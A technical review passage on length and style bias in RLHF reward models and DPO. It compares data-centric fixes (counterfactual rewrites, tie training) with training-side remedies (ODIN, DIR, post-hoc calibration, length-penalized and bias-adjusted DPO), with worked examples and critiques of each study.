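The human verdicts on length need some caution. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9% on the 89 length pairs left after removing ties and three-way splits, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. That implies the judges were unanimous on only about one pair in six, whereas three people flipping coins would be unanimous on one in four. As a group, the judges still favoured the shorter version more than chance would explain, so the skew of 33.7% is informative. Their verdict on any single pair is much less informative, and miscalibration depends on those individual verdicts.

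The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature with people's choices and with the reward models' choices. The correlations averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, so on average people slightly disfavoured these features and the models favoured them. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, which is all the paper compares when it describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences.

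### What the training labels showed

All four reward models were trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, the dataset that Wang and colleagues later reweighted. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs to see whether the labels explained the models' preferences. The labels plausibly explained the preference for structure, because when only one response used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one response used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

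The length results give less support to the data-centric view. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter version. So the labels in this sample don't seem to have favoured length, yet the reward models did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests that models amplify subtle artifacts in the data, but these labels show no clear preference for length that the models could have amplified. The labels could still favour length in some kinds of pair, because a raw correlation can miss a preference that other pairs cancel out.

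### Training against the longer version

To reduce the biases, the researchers had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to a rejected response, and they labelled the original chosen response the winner over this new version. They then fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs, 1,000 of them for length. The changes, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
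|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Vagueness and jargon account for nearly all of the improvement. For length, the models' skew fell to about 45%, closer to the human 33.7%, but the change in miscalibration is well within the noise. This may be a limit of the measure, because a model can't agree much better with judgments that are close to random.

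Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. The reward models' preference for structure had already matched people's, and their preference for sycophancy had been weaker than people's, so training against both features made these preferences too weak. The method carries this risk because the better answer in every added pair has less of the feature. Pairs that target length therefore teach a model that longer answers are worse, rather than just teaching it to ignore length.

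### Same content at another length, and the reverse

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built two kinds of counterfactual pair on a much larger scale. They started from the RLHFlow collection and kept pairs in which the chosen response was clearly longer. From these they sampled 50,000, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the responses in two ways:

- **Same content, different length.** The rewriter adds or removes filler, repeats or prunes sentences, paraphrases, or changes the format, until the response falls in the same length band as its rival. There are five bands, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens.
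- **Different content, same length.** The rewriter removes details, swaps facts or turns figurative phrases into literal ones, while the response stays in its band.

The first kind tests for bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long response $A$ above a shorter response $B$. Its preference flips if it scores $B$ above $A'$, a version of $A$ with the same content at $B$'s length. Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased if the preference flips for more than half of the pair's rewritten versions. By this rule, 47% of the pairs were biased for a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model from 2023.

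For training, they took the biased pairs and labelled $B$ the winner over $A'$. They also added pairs in which $A$ beats $A''$, a version of $A$ with the same length but altered content. Training on many pairs of equal length is meant to make the model rely on content. The final set had 412,286 pairs.

Both labels are less reliable than the scheme suggests. The biased reward model, not a person, assigns the label "$B$ beats $A'$" by comparing the two responses at equal length. Any change in wording can flip a close comparison, and the test has no control rewrite that keeps the length the same, so 47% may overstate the bias. The label "$A$ beats $A''$" is correct only if changing the content makes it worse. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriter turns "Studying improves cognitive skills" into "Reading books enhances memory and focus", which isn't obviously worse.

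The reward-model results are hard to call a success. The last column below shows how often the model agreed with people on Chatbot Arena pairs where they preferred a much shorter response. ODIN is an earlier method that gives a reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

| Reward model | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, chat only | Shorter winner picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.6% | 71.8% | 24.9% |
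| ODIN | 49.6% | 49.9% | 46.3% |
| Original, retrained on the new pairs | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.3% |
| Base model, trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 46.6% | 50.8% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. But general performance was already at chance, except on chat, where the model lost its 72% accuracy after the new training. The rise from 25% to 49% in the last column would happen either if the model had stopped favouring length or if it had stopped distinguishing the responses at all.

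The results for the policies were better. PPO with the original reward model gave answers that averaged 2,048 characters and beat those of Llama 2 7B 28.5% of the time on AlpacaEval. With the retrained reward model, the answers averaged 1,118 characters and won 32.6% of the time, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Short answers alone don't explain this, because the ODIN policy's answers were about as short and won only 11.3%. The retrained model must have learned something useful that RewardBench didn't detect. It is unclear what that was, and a 3-billion-parameter policy that tends to ramble is easy to improve by shortening its answers.

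### Ties

The added pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* always favour the response with less of the feature. Tie training instead uses ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, and a coin flip decides which response is labelled the winner. Moya and colleagues mix these ties with the ordinary pairs and train with the usual DPO loss.

The earlier example of 100 pairs with a length agreement of 60% makes the difference plain. Here is what happens to the reward model's length weight as pairs are added:

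| Pairs added | Shorter response always wins | Random labels (ties) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| 100 | −0.85 | 0.20 |

One-sided pairs reduce length bias quickly, but a developer has to stop adding them before they reverse it. Ties reduce the bias more slowly without reversing it, because their random labels only pull the weight on length towards zero.

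With more than one feature, the same reasoning uses the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ of the feature differences. If a share $\alpha$ of the training data consists of ordinary pairs and the rest of ties, the weights settle at

$$\tilde\theta^\star_{\mathrm{mix}}\approx\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{mix}}^{-1}\,\mu,\qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{mix}}=\alpha\,\Sigma+(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{tie}}$$

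Ties have random labels, so their mean difference is zero and they add nothing to $\mu$. $\Sigma_{\mathrm{tie}}$ is nonzero only in the block for spurious features, so ties penalize weight on just those features. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.48 for quality and 0.05 for length. If half the data are ties with the same mean squared difference in length, the weights become 0.49 and 0.03. Ties also help when balancing overcorrects. In the same example, equalizing average lengths gave a length weight of −0.16, and the same number of ties moves it to −0.08.

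A larger contrast between the two responses strengthens the effect. When spurious features have mean squared difference $\lambda_0$ in the ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in the ties, Moya and colleagues prove, under their simplifying assumptions, that the spurious weights shrink at least to a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their former size. With half the data ties and $\sigma^2=\lambda_0$, that is a half. With $\sigma^2=5\lambda_0$ it is a sixth.

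Shrinking the bias leaves its cause in place, because the ordinary pairs still have a mean difference. *Style-Debiased DPO* therefore labels every tie against the style that the data favour, and gives the ties enough weight to cancel the mean difference exactly. Moya and colleagues warn that labelling ties in one direction introduces its own bias. In the worked case with equal numbers of ties, exact cancellation would leave a length weight of −0.08 after full training, compared with +0.03 with random labels. *Style-Debiased DPO* avoids this only by keeping training short enough that the weights stay near their starting point.

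### One tie from prompt to loss

Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and two responses:

- $A$: "Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water."
- $B$: "That is a good thing to know when you are cooking eggs. What you will want to do is boil it for ten minutes. Once those ten minutes have passed, put it in cold water."

$B$ contains no fact that $A$ lacks, so the pair counts as a tie if the extra words neither help nor annoy. Suppose the reference model gives $A$ a log-probability of −18.0 and $B$ one of −52.0, and a policy tuned on length-biased data gives them −18.6 and −48.5. The policy has made $A$ a little less likely and $B$ a good deal more likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are

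$$0.1\times(-18.6+18.0)=-0.06\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times(-48.5+52.0)=0.35$$

The margin $m$, the difference between them, is 0.41 in favour of $B$. Nothing but padding can account for it.

If the coin flip makes $B$ the winner, the DPO loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.41)=0.51$, and the update makes $B$ more likely with a strength of $1-\sigma(0.41)=0.40$. If it makes $A$ the winner, the loss is 0.92, and the update makes $B$ less likely with a strength of 0.60. Since both labels are equally likely, the policy moves away from $B$ with an average strength of 0.10. A single tie can still move the policy toward $B$, so the correction requires many ties.

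In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues derive this average push for a log-linear policy. Let $d$ be the difference in spurious features between the two responses. The gradient of the tie's loss, averaged over both labels, is

$$g_{\text{quality}}=0,\qquad g_{\text{spurious}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right)d$$

A DPO gradient is a multiple of the feature difference between the two responses. In a tie, the quality part of that difference is zero, so the tie doesn't directly change the quality weights. They may still shift a little afterwards, as training on the ordinary pairs adjusts them to the smaller weight on length.

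The formula also shows why some ties have no effect on training. If the policy gives both responses the same implicit reward, then $m=0$ and the gradient vanishes, because the updates from labeling each response the winner are equal and opposite. Ties are therefore useful only for correcting a preference that the policy already has.

### Choosing ties by their margin

Because ties differ so much in effect, Moya and colleagues ask which ones to add when computing time is limited. For log-linear policies and small tie weights, their exact answer is an influence score, which multiplies the strength of the push, $\tanh(m/2)$, by a measure of whether the push opposes the policy's current spurious preferences. Computing the second factor requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature.

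A cheaper rule ranks the ties by the absolute size of their margin and takes the largest. Margins need only the log-probabilities from the two models, as in the egg example. If the feature differences in the pool follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

$$m\,\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right)$$

so a tie with a margin of 1 is worth nearly four times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. The sign doesn't matter, because it depends only on which response one names first.

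In the original tie-training paper, Moya and colleagues first tried ties on a language model with the hotel task, where a model trained with plain DPO had relied on irrelevant details such as lobby size. Adding ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% when the correlation was reversed, with no loss on data like the training data.

The later paper uses a harder version of the task. The researchers build a tie by replacing seven irrelevant fields in the better hotel's profile, including building age, chain tier and number of employees, with another hotel's. Price, distance and rating stay the same. In a second task, they insert blue diamond emojis into pairs of safe and unsafe answers, usually putting more in the safe one. They then build a tie by deleting every diamond from the safe answer.

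When the correlation was reversed, the model trained without ties picked the better hotel only 30.5% of the time. Adding 500 randomly picked ties to 5,000 ordinary pairs raised this to 74.6%, and adding the 500 ties with the largest margins raised it to 92.1%. On the emoji task, 500 random ties gave 59.3% and the 500 with the largest margins gave 68.4%. Ranking by margin, which takes less compute, did as well as the influence score on hotels and better on emojis. The model could have learned the reversed shortcut, favoring old hotels with small lobbies, so the researchers also tested it on profiles whose irrelevant fields carried no information. Hotel accuracy on these profiles rose from 73.4% to 92.9%, which rules out a reversed shortcut as the explanation.

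Using all 2,000 ties gave even better results, at 95.3% and 75.5%, so selection saves computing time more than it improves the final model. On the emoji task, however, using the full pool lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model had stopped relying on a cue that predicted the label there. Large margins had the same advantage in a single run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model.

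The gains above come from retraining with the ties from the start. When the researchers instead continued training the finished, biased model, its accuracy improved, but it still separated equally good responses. Its average squared margin on held-out hotel ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas retraining had cut it to 0.5.

None of these experiments varied length. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a reason for care with ties found in real data. In machine translation and summarization, adding tied pairs in the ordinary way made models worse at the task. Two variants of DPO that treat a tie as a third possible outcome, beside a win for either response, avoided this decline. The decline likely happened because two translations of equal overall quality can have different strengths, one more accurate and the other more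 fluent, so random labels weaken what the model learns about accuracy and fluency too.

### When the rewriter changes more than length

Length is harder to change in isolation than an emoji or a hotel's lobby size, which can be deleted exactly. A program can lengthen a text without changing its content by repeating it, but the result doesn't read like normal writing. Natural padding requires a rewriter, in practice a language model, and the quality of the counterfactual pairs depends on how well the model avoids changing anything else.

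The example pair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* doesn't fully separate length from quality. The short version states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. It is stuffier but also more informative, so a reward model that prefers it hasn't clearly made a mistake. Rewriting twice cancels changes that both rewrites make, such as smoother grammar, but not the difference in facts, which are added when the text is lengthened and removed when it is shortened. The researchers also applied the double rewrite only to their measurements. In their training pairs, the preferred response is an original and the rejected one has been rewritten once by GPT-4o, so a reward model could lower its loss by learning to score GPT-4o's prose lower.

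Kim and colleagues checked their rewrites with a classifier trained to recognize whether a rewrite kept the original meaning, and it rejected about 1% or fewer. That low rate could mean that GPT-4o-mini rewrites very faithfully or that the classifier is lenient. Some of the permitted edits, such as turning prose into bullet points, change more than length.

An unfaithful rewrite is especially harmful in a tie. In the worked case where half the data are ties, suppose the longer version is also better, by half a unit of quality for each unit of length. The random labels then train the model as if better and longer responses won no more often than worse and shorter ones. The weights are 0.45 for quality and −0.08 for length, compared with 0.49 and 0.03 for true ties. So ties can overshoot after all, giving length a negative weight, if the extra length adds content. Moya and colleagues expect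 near-ties to work about as well as exact ones. That is reasonable when the remaining differences in quality are small and unrelated to length, but they are related to length if the rewriter adds facts whenever it adds words.

Choosing ties by margin could make this worse. A large margin may mean that the policy overvalues padding, or that it correctly favors a longer version that is better. Selecting for large margins would therefore pick the worst rewrites along with the best ties. The hotel and emoji experiments avoid this problem because their ties are exact by construction. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties on natural data.

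People could check before training that the responses in each tie are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* proposed choosing responses that look equally good on careful inspection but differ at a quick glance, though such ties, like ordinary labels, are limited by the quality of the careful judgment. The length pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggest that few rewrites would pass this check, because many readers don't find a padded answer and a plain one equally good. Judges could answer that there was no difference, but in at least 89 of the 100 pairs a majority picked a winner, usually the shorter version.

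## The view that training creates most of the bias

If length bias arises mainly in training, better preference pairs will remove only a small part of it. On this view, the labels favour longer responses slightly, if at all, and training turns that slight preference into a strong one. Developers should then correct the loss function or the reward model and can leave the data alone.

The case starts from the contrast between a small length gap in the preference data and a much larger increase in length after training. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared response lengths before and after DPO on two datasets of human comparisons. Chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the Anthropic-HH dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit post summaries. After DPO, Pythia 2.8B, a small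 open model, gave answers about twice as long on average, with lengths well outside the usual range of the data. Park and colleagues link this to extrapolation, since the implicit reward is learned from texts of ordinary length and nothing in the data corrects it on longer ones.

A reward model can score longer responses higher even when the rejected responses in its training data are longer on average. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the Skywork preference data, where the average length is 623 tokens for the prompt plus the chosen response and 707 for the prompt plus the rejected one. The model's scores on RM-Bench still rose with length (correlation 0.53). They conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself is prone to picking up such simple patterns.

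Some results from earlier sections fit this view too. On RLCD, reward still correlated with length after balancing. The features tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with reward models' choices. DPO on MultiPref lengthened answers but hardly changed their formatting, although annotators favoured length and formatting about equally.

### What reward models memorize

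In a July 2026 study, Verhoeven and colleagues used the PRISM and COMMUNITY datasets to examine what a reward model retains about the pairs it trained on and what it applies to new ones. In PRISM, the first answers come from 21 models, and users rate each answer from 1 to 100. In COMMUNITY, a single Llama model writes four answers and the user picks the best. The English part of COMMUNITY yields 137,000 pairs.

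For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets. Every pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. They kept each user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out one. Counterfactual memorization (CM) is the difference that training on a pair makes to the prediction for that pair:

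$$\mathrm{CM}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w\succ y_l)\mid\text{pair in training data}\big]}_{\mathrm{TM}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w\succ y_l)\mid\text{pair held out}\big]}_{\mathrm{TG}}$$

TM stands for training memorization and TG for testing generalization. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and prefers the answer "Canberra" to a paragraph about the city's history (the numbers here are invented). The 20 models that trained on this pair give the short answer an average probability of 0.80, which is TM. The other five give it an average of 0.35, which is TG, so CM is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. The models that never saw the pair give the paragraph the higher probability, and the rest get it right only because they have memorized an exception. If another user preferred the paragraph, its average probabilities might be 0.92 and 0.85, for a CM of 0.07. A low CM is ambiguous,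 since 0.30 and 0.23 would also give 0.07, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed TM and TG separately.

The researchers described each response by 84 features, including length, politeness, refusal and sycophancy, and added the datasets' information about users and conversations. They then used a small neural network to predict TM, TG and CM from the differences between chosen and rejected responses. It explained 39% of the variation in CM on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. They used Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

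Their first finding is that reward models use memory on easy pairs. The wider the gap between a user's ratings of two responses, the better the models did on the pair after training on it. On held-out pairs, the gap made little difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because memory would be more useful for close or controversial comparisons that general rules can't settle. On PRISM, the training loss included a term based on the rating gap, which may have produced part of the effect. The same pattern appeared on COMMUNITY, where the researchers estimated the gap from other users' annotations and the loss did not use it directly.

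The models also memorized incidental features of how each dataset was collected. On PRISM, the strongest determinant of their predictions was which language model had written each response. They favoured some of the 21 writers, did badly on held-out pairs in which a disfavoured writer had won, and could fit those pairs only by memorizing them. This pattern is only partly spurious, since people preferred much the same writers, but a rule about writing style will be of little use when the responses come from other language models. On COMMUNITY, one of the strongest determinants was whether the user had at most a secondary education. These users didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the feature seems to reflect how the researchers collected the data.

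The last finding is that the models relied heavily on length, complexity and compliance with the request when judging unseen pairs. They generalized well to pairs in which the longer or more compliant response had won, but had to memorize the exceptions. A separate analysis used features found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a model's internal states into a few recognizable features) and gave a similar result on PRISM. In the most heavily memorized pairs, the winning responses were short, sometimes a single word. In the pairs that models predicted well whether or not they had trained on them, the winners were long, neutral and fully compliant. The contrast was much weaker on COMMUNITY.

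It is debatable how much this supports the training view. Verhoeven and colleagues treat a feature as overgeneralized if it matters more for held-out pairs than for familiar ones. But a model that has memorized a pair's label relies less on any general rule for that pair, so some difference would appear even if the rule were exactly as strong as the labels justify. If the rule is right 60% of the time, the 40% of pairs it gets wrong will also look like memorized exceptions. Counterfactual memorization doesn't measure whether the model exaggerates the rule. To test that, one would group held-out pairs by difference in length and compare the model's average probability that the longer response wins with how often it does win. If the probability averages 75% where the longer response wins 60% of the time, the model has exaggerated the rule.

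The models were also small, and the researchers overtrained them on purpose. They tuned a number of parameters equal to about 2% of those in Llama-3.2-1B and made three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one (65% against 63% on PRISM, 72% against 69% on COMMUNITY). When they repeated a reduced version with a 3-billion-parameter model, all the memorization scores correlated strongly with the originals, and the same groups of features mattered most. They present their results as associations, not causes, don't extend the conclusion to models above 10 billion parameters, and leave DPO for later work.

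### Taking length out of a reward model

Several remedies accept the pairs as they are. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. In training, the sum of the two has to predict the label:

$$\mathcal{L}^R=-\log\sigma\big(r^Q(y_w)+r^L(y_w)-r^Q(y_l)-r^L(y_l)\big)$$

A second loss pushes length into one output and out of the other:

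$$\mathcal{L}^L=\big|\rho(r^Q,\,\mathrm{len})\big|-\rho(r^L,\,\mathrm{len})$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch. The minimum is −1, where the length output follows length perfectly and the quality output is uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and tunes the policy on $r^Q$ alone. Whatever part of the labels length could explain has gone into the discarded output, so the quality output no longer needs to account for it.

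Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared policies by their win score at each average length, so that a method couldn't look better just by lengthening its answers. The two-output model beat an ordinary reward model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, even when the ordinary model had more tuning, including a penalty per token and a cap on rewards.

Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. A reward that rises with length up to 300 tokens and then falls could have a correlation near zero and still depend on length. Li and colleagues therefore use mutual information, which is zero only if knowing one quantity says nothing about the other. Their method, DIR, aims for

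$$\max_\phi\; I(\text{preference};\,x,y,\bar y)-\lambda\, I(\text{preference};\,b)$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two responses, $b$ records whether the chosen one is longer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a language model. Maximizing a lower bound on the first amounts to the usual reward-model loss. For the second, a small classifier $q$ looks at $H$, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and guesses $b$. The penalty is an estimate of how much the guesses reveal, over a batch of $B$ pairs:

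$$\hat I=\frac1B\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid H_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j}\log q(b_j\mid H_i)\Big]$$

Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs in a batch. If the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for every pair, the first term averages $\ln 0.9=-0.11$. The second term scores each prediction against every answer in the batch and averages −1.20, so the penalty is 1.10. If the classifier gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make the classifier fail.

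With this penalty, the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench fell from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods tested, but most of the correlation remained. The classifier predicts only which response is longer, not by how much, which may limit what the penalty can remove. A policy trained with PPO on the DIR reward still beat the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, and its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

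Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone as well and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they average the scores of many responses of similar length. If $\bar r(\ell)$ is the average score near length $\ell$, the corrected difference between two responses is

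$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\big(\bar r(|y_1|)-\bar r(|y_2|)\big)$$

Suppose a response of 1,200 characters scores 2.1 and one of 400 characters scores 1.6, while responses near those lengths average 1.8 and 0.9. The longer response leads by 0.5, but its length would normally give it a lead of 0.9. The corrected difference is therefore −0.4, and the shorter response wins. Instead of simple averages, Huang and colleagues use a locally weighted regression, which fits a smooth curve and gives nearby lengths more influence.

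This correction requires no labels or training, and it takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses. It raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, with larger gains for models with a stronger bias toward length. It assumes that true quality, on average, doesn't vary with length. Where longer responses really are better, the correction removes some of the score that reflects their quality.

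### Accounting for length inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward to correct, so Park and colleagues changed the objective. They subtract $\alpha$ for every token from the reward that the policy maximizes, then repeat the derivation of DPO. The prompt-only term cancels as before, and the loss becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\Big],\qquad u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

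The extra term accounts for some of the longer responses' wins before the policy has learned anything. With $\alpha=0.01$, a gap of 50 tokens and a policy that hasn't yet changed ($u=0$), the update has a strength of $1-\sigma(0.5)=0.38$ if the longer response won and $1-\sigma(-0.5)=0.62$ if the shorter one won. Plain DPO would use 0.50 for both.

The resulting answers were only slightly longer than those from before tuning. A high $\beta$ also keeps answers short, but it lowers their quality. When Park and colleagues compared runs with the same average length, runs that combined a low $\beta$ with the length term had higher win rates than those that relied on a high $\beta$, by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries.

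The developer has to choose $\alpha$, and a poor choice can do damage. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that the published value of 0.02 cut answers to 138 tokens, less than half their length before tuning. Their own method, bias-adjusted DPO (September 2026), learns the size of the correction from the votes instead:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

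Here $\delta$ is 1 for a response with the declared attribute, such as being long, and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bonus for that attribute, and it is used only during training. With a bonus of 0.8, the first update has a strength of 0.31 if the annotator preferred the long response and 0.69 if they preferred the short one.

Giving every annotator a free parameter works badly. Each parameter is trained only on one person's votes, so with 227 annotators their average moves 227 times more slowly under gradient descent than a single shared parameter. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use either one bonus for everybody or a shared average plus individual deviations. Since votes cannot separate a shared bias from real quality, the method also needs a convention for how much the policy should use the attribute. The default is to stay near the reference model's rate,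 but a developer can set a target rate instead.

On the data with planted name preferences, bias-adjusted DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO had caused. On MultiPref it removed about half of the added length:

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap | Tokens, 8B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO, one shared bonus | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
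| DPO with a length term ($\alpha=0.005$) | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |

The gap is the policy's accuracy in predicting held-out votes on pairs that differ clearly in length, minus its accuracy on other pairs. Ferrara and colleagues take a gap of zero to mean the bias is gone, and the negative values in the last row to mean a new preference for short answers.

A policy with no length bias could still produce a negative gap. Suppose the better response always leads by 1 in true score, and annotators add 0.8 to the score of the longer response. A policy that judges only quality agrees with 73% of votes on pairs of similar length. Where lengths differ, it agrees with 86% of votes if the better response is longer and 55% if it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, the average is 70%, so the gap is −0.03. The length term may therefore have overcorrected less than the table suggests, and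 bias-adjusted DPO may have left some bias in place.

### The penalty compared with filtering

Li and colleagues also compared their penalty with removing the biased pairs. They planted the same biases as Zhang and colleagues, towards bold text (0.7% of pairs) and lists (1.4%), and trained four reward models. One uses an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, which penalizes the correlation between reward and formatting. The last column averages the four accuracies that Li and colleagues report on a filtered version of RewardBench.

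| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ordinary loss | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Biased pairs removed | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Correlation penalty | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% |

Filtering removed the formatting bias as completely as either penalty did, but accuracy dropped on all four parts of the benchmark, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Li and colleagues conclude that naive filtering makes it harder for the model to learn robust signals.

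The drop in accuracy is surprisingly large. There are only about 1,500 planted pairs, and the two responses in each have the same content, so the pairs contain no information about quality. Removing only those pairs should hardly have changed accuracy. The filter may also have removed ordinary pairs in which the chosen response had more formatting, and losing those useful comparisons would explain the drop. Or formatting may itself help on RewardBench, if the right answers there tend to have more of it. The comparison is a good reason to be careful with crude filters, but it doesn't show that the labels were harmless, because removing biased pairs did remove the bias.

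### How much the labels can explain

People who blame the data can reply that a model can exaggerate only a pattern that is already there. They can also show that a mild imbalance is enough to produce a large effect. Take Park and colleagues' summaries, where chosen responses are 2.7 tokens longer on average and lengths have a standard deviation of about 14. If length were the only feature, and the two lengths in a pair were independent, the single-feature formula from earlier would give a weight of

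$$\frac{2\times2.7}{13.9^2+13.4^2+2.7^2}\approx0.014$$

per token. Ideal tuning with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the probability of a response by $\exp(0.14)$ for each token. If the reference model's lengths follow a normal distribution with the same spread as the chosen summaries, that raises the average by $0.142\times13.9^2\approx27$ tokens, from about 37 to about 64. An imbalance of under three tokens therefore predicts an increase of some 70%, not far short of the doubling that Park and colleagues observed.

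The estimate is rough, but it weakens the argument based on the mismatch in size. It still leaves some support for the view that training creates most of the bias, because the predicted rise from the same labels is only 5 tokens when $\beta=0.5$.

Training on the Skywork data could produce a positive weight on length even though chosen responses there are shorter on average, because the average difference is the wrong measure when length and quality are correlated. On the scale of the earlier worked case, suppose chosen responses are 0.5 better and 0.1 shorter on average, and the mean product of the two differences is −0.4 because many of the long responses are poor. The fitted weights are then 0.55 for quality and +0.12 for length. The length weight is positive because long responses, though they lose more often than they win, lose less often than their quality would predict. Whether the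 Skywork data are like this is unknown. The correlation of 0.53 also appears to pool responses to different prompts. Bradley-Terry training leaves the overall level of scores for each prompt arbitrary, so part of the correlation could come from prompts that happen to have both long responses and high scores.

Another objection is that *ODIN*, calibration, DIR and both versions of DPO all require the developer to name the bias beforehand and measure it in every response, so a bias that nobody has thought of stays in the model. Balancing by length has the same limitation, but better labels could in principle remove biases without anyone naming them.

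Recent work only partly removes the need to specify biases in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. Someone must still list the attributes to correct for. For each one, the method finds the direction in the representation that varies with the attribute and weakens the layer's dependence on it. Given a new dataset, the method chooses which edits to apply using only the responses and their scores, without labels. Across five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%.

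Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a model could do without the list if annotators differ enough. If every annotator cares about accuracy, while one also likes length and another likes bullet points, then accuracy is the factor they share. Under further assumptions, including that rewards are linear in the factors, the data are enough to isolate it. The proof requires that no spurious factor influences every annotator, so it doesn't cover a preference for length that they all share, a limit that Ferrara and colleagues also ran into.

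The success of one of these remedies is not evidence of where the bias came from, because a length penalty shortens answers whether the preference for length entered through the labels or through training. *ODIN* attributes verbosity largely to human raters who prefer longer responses, but it changes the reward model because the quality of human data is difficult to control.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

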